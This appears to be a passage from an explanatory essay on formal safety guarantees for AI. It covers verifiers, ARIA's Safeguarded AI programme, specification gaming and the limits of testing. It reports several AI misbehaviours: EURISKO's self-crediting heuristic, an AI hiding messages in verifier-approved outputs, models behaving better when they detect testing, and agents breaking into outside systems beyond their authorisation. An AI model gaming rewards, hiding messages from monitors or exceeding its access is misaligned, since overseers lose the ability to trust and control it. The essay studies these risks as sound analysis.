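| Non-generative learned | Yes, under similar conditions, plus a fixed seed if a planner draws actions at random | Partly; people can read the scores and costs but not the embeddings behind them | Easily for a hand-written cost; otherwise by retraining or editing weights |
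| Hybrid | Only if both the network and the solver are repeatable | Yes from the formal statements onward, but not how the network produced them | Easily for a wrong rule, but a network that mistranslates may repeat the mistake |

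## What can be guaranteed about a system's conduct

Tracing and correcting a wrong drug recommendation helps the next patient, but a hospital also wants some assurance before the software advises anyone. Soundness guarantees only that conclusions follow from the rules, and guardrail costs apply only to the states a planner predicts. To guarantee anything about what happens to the patient, developers have to connect the system's behavior to its effects in the world.

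### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose making this connection with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. An output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. The guarantee is a bound on a probability:

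P(the system breaks the specification | the world model) ≤ δ

Take a robot arm working near people. The specification might be that the moving arm must never come within 10 cm of anyone's hand. The world model might state that the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, that it travels at most 10 cm while stopping, and that hands move no faster than 2 metres per second. A hand can then cover 40 cm before the arm stops, so the verifier lets the arm keep moving only while every hand is at least this far away:

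10 cm + 40 cm + 10 cm = 60 cm

Within this model δ is zero, and the verifier doesn't have to predict where a hand will go. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it includes everything that can happen, along with much that won't. The drawback is that the arm will often stop for hands that would not have come near it.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the camera gives the wrong position for the hand, or if someone swings a hand at 3 metres per second, because the hand covers 60 cm while the robot arm is stopping. It also doesn't cover elbows, or hot coffee in the cup the robot arm is carrying, because the specification doesn't include them.

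Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the first kind of gap. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps within the model, then

P(safe in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the formula LeCun used against language models, and here too the probability shrinks with every step. If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The real probability may be higher, since an error in the model need not cause harm. But someone has to estimate ε by observing the world, so a formal guarantee about physical effects always depends partly on observation.

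The three components can each be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on numbered scales.

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
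| Specification (0–7) | Instructions in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI (2) | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties (3) | Everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | A standard set of tests (2) | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check (10) |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above on its verifier scale. A JEPA planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC has a world model at about level 1 on the paper's separate scale for world models, so even a perfect verifier could only show that its plans are safe according to a network nobody can audit.

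### What critics doubt

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. This is a good objection to proving things about the model itself, but Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier checks outputs, so the network that produces them doesn't need to be understood. In the robot example, the verifier needs only the arm's next command and the distance to the nearest hand.

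His other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a world model just moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Andrew Dickson, another critic, makes a similar point with the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified its onboard software, but no proof covered the landing itself.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. This largely answers Dickson's further objection that proofs would need complete data about starting conditions, because a model that works with ranges does not need exact starting values. The reply also recommends a monitor that compares the model with incoming data and switches to a more cautious policy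 when the two don't match.

The reply is less convincing on whether engineers can build sound models of complicated places. One of its examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that used three imaginary springs to represent the rubber on the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it has no certified error bound, as the reply acknowledges, so it doesn't meet the reply's own standard.

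Dickson also reads the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero, when engineers can usually offer only estimates. According to the reply, there are several options in between. A verifier might prove that two machines never run at the same time, or that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. It might also run a calculation that would reach a correct bound if it continued forever. This guarantee is much weaker, because nobody knows how far off the estimate is when the computer stops.

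Guarantees may still be useful even if they hold only for short periods, as Dickson expects. The reply describes a design in which a capable but unproven controller runs a machine while a simple backup stands by. A verifier looks two steps ahead and checks only that the backup could still bring the machine to safety. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at once. This design suits a robot arm, which can stop, but not an assistant that sends emails, because no backup can recall them.

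The two sides disagree most sharply about biology. Some supporters of formal verification want DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for people, which Hatfield-Dodds compares to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The reply proposes a narrower test of whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies and covers only one route to harm, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues' own example of a specification includes toxic chemicals. The reply concedes that the full scheme is too hard for now.

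A capable AI might also hide a message in an output that the verifier approves. The reply suggests requiring a proof that the approved solution is the only one, so that the AI can choose only whether to give it, which can convey one bit of information. But few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer. If the verifier would accept any of 1,024 delivery schedules, the AI's choice among them can convey 10 bits.

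Dickson doubts that any chatbot will come with a proof that it never misinforms, and the reply agrees that ordinary language is too open for this kind of guarantee. The reply recommends the method for fields with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This limit is reasonable, but it excludes much of what people use language models for.

### What became of ARIA's programme

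Dalrymple set out to put these ideas into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme he launched and now advises. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

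ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper, but stopped that part of the plan in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect AI companies to produce many of the necessary capabilities anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), his successor, Ammann, moves the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs, and writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

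ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications. The agency had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but concluded that rapid progress had disproved this. Openly available AI is a problem for any gatekeeper, which can protect people only from the systems that someone has put behind it.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for teams that build important software with machine-checked proofs, and for a separate team that spends one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break that software. ARIA wants the software attacked even after it is proved correct because the specification may be incomplete, the list of expected attacks may omit one, and the hardware and other software assumed to work in the proof may fail.

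Cost has been the main obstacle to verified software. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, or little more than one line per engineer per working day. ARIA expects AI to make verification much cheaper, and cites a test in which language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language and 27% in Lean.

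Most of the programme's results so far are groundwork. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams should together produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The team working on medicine supplies has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the supply chains. In November 2026, ARIA was still reviewing proposals for the cybersecurity work. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

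ARIA has therefore kept the part of the plan that critics dispute least. Hatfield-Dodds says he broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, and Dickson's Mars example assumes that software proofs work. ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly, and does not say that modelling physical systems proved impossible. But the programme will now do less to test the claim Dickson doubts most, that useful guarantees can extend to the physical world.

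### Following the rules without doing what people want

A program can obey every rule it has and still behave in ways nobody intended. In 1981, Lenat used EURISKO, his program that invented its own heuristics, to design a fleet of warships for a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player had a budget of a trillion credits. EURISKO's fleet won with many small, slow ships. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to reward mobile fleets, so EURISKO's next fleet destroyed its own damaged ships to keep them from slowing the rest, and it won again. Lenat, who had steered the search, gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

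These tricks were legal and harmless, but EURISKO also found one that interfered with its work. The program gave each heuristic a score that rose when it helped to make a discovery. Lenat noticed that one heuristic's score kept rising, although it did nothing useful, because it looked for valuable new discoveries and added its own name to the list of their creators. The program applied its scoring rule correctly, but the rule did not require a heuristic to have contributed to the discovery. Lenat eventually put part of the program's code where the heuristics couldn't change it.

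Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, did far more harm with a much simpler rule. It was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year:

assumed income per fortnight = yearly income / 26

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The formula would spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would then treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and could demand money back unless she proved otherwise.

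The calculation was deterministic and anyone could follow the arithmetic, but the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the unlawful debts totalled at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that money from about 381,000 of those people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

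The government chose a rule that the law did not allow, although it had received internal legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on it. This was not an accidental mistranslation of the kind a language model might make with a hospital guideline. The short formula made the error easy to demonstrate in court, which is a fair point in favor of explicit rules, but the scheme still ran for four years. A verifier would have approved it if the specification had been to average each person's income correctly, and would have rejected it only if someone had written the legal requirement into the specification.

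### How much testing can establish

Nobody has written an exact specification for much of what people want from software. Suppose a caller asks a hospital's telephone assistant whether his neighbour is a patient there. A language model instructed to be discreet will probably decline politely, although nobody has defined discretion in logic. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that even a rule against harmful advice would be hard to formalise, because the specification would need either a very detailed world model or a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. Generative systems can follow such norms without a formal definition, which is an advantage over systems that need one.

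The evidence that the assistant will be discreet next time is statistical. If each call has an independent probability p of going wrong, the chance of n test calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is the upper bound with 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 calls without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a national service taking a million calls a day could still have up to 300 failures daily. Testers would need about three million calls without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

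A test with no failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it may seem. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and suggest that its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

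The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. If the 10,000 calls consist of 100 questions asked 100 times each, we learn little from them about how the system will handle a new question. Conditions can change after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once drivers are used to them.

Attackers look for the cases that testers missed. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has since announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and its chain of thought may not show this.

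Most of these limits apply to any system that people can judge only by testing it. A hospital would also need a representative set of patients to find out how often Cyc's default rules lead to a wrong conclusion.

### Limits on access

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests, well beyond what the agents were authorised to do. The incidents show that instructions and training were not enough to keep capable agents within those limits. They do not give a failure rate on their own, because that also depends on how many comparable runs went well.

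In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued for something similar in 2024, with the burden of proof on developers above some level of risk. A safety case can combine proofs with test results, but its assumptions need as much scrutiny as its evidence. For example, if two monitors each miss 1% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 0.01% of harmful actions will get past both. If the monitors share half their misses, 0.5% will get past both, 50 times as many.

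Some of the best evidence in a safety case may be unrelated to how the system reasons. If a hospital's software has no credentials for the pharmacy's ordering system, and the login works properly, the software can't order a drug. This is true whether the software is a Prolog program, a JEPA planner or a language model. Soundness, by contrast, comes from the inference engine, so restricting what a language model can access doesn't make its reasoning sound.

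Dalrymple and colleagues list several such limits that engineers might be able to prove, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. These are much simpler to specify than "do no harm". An access limit blocks a whole channel, such as the internet, while a verifier used as a gate checks each output and can let the safe ones through, provided that someone has specified what safe means.

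An access limit depends on the software and settings that enforce it. In the 2026 incidents, the tests were supposed to be isolated from the systems that the agents broke into. Verified software could help, and in the 2025 interview Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for demonstrating ARIA's tools. But verification would not prevent every escape. ARIA says its proofs would not cover misconfigured systems, deception of employees or compromised suppliers, and Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that people had misconfigured. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind that proofs about code could stop.

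Strict limits also make a system less useful, since an assistant that can't order drugs can't save the pharmacist any work. And they don't prevent bad advice, because software with no access to the pharmacy can still recommend the wrong drug to a doctor who has access.
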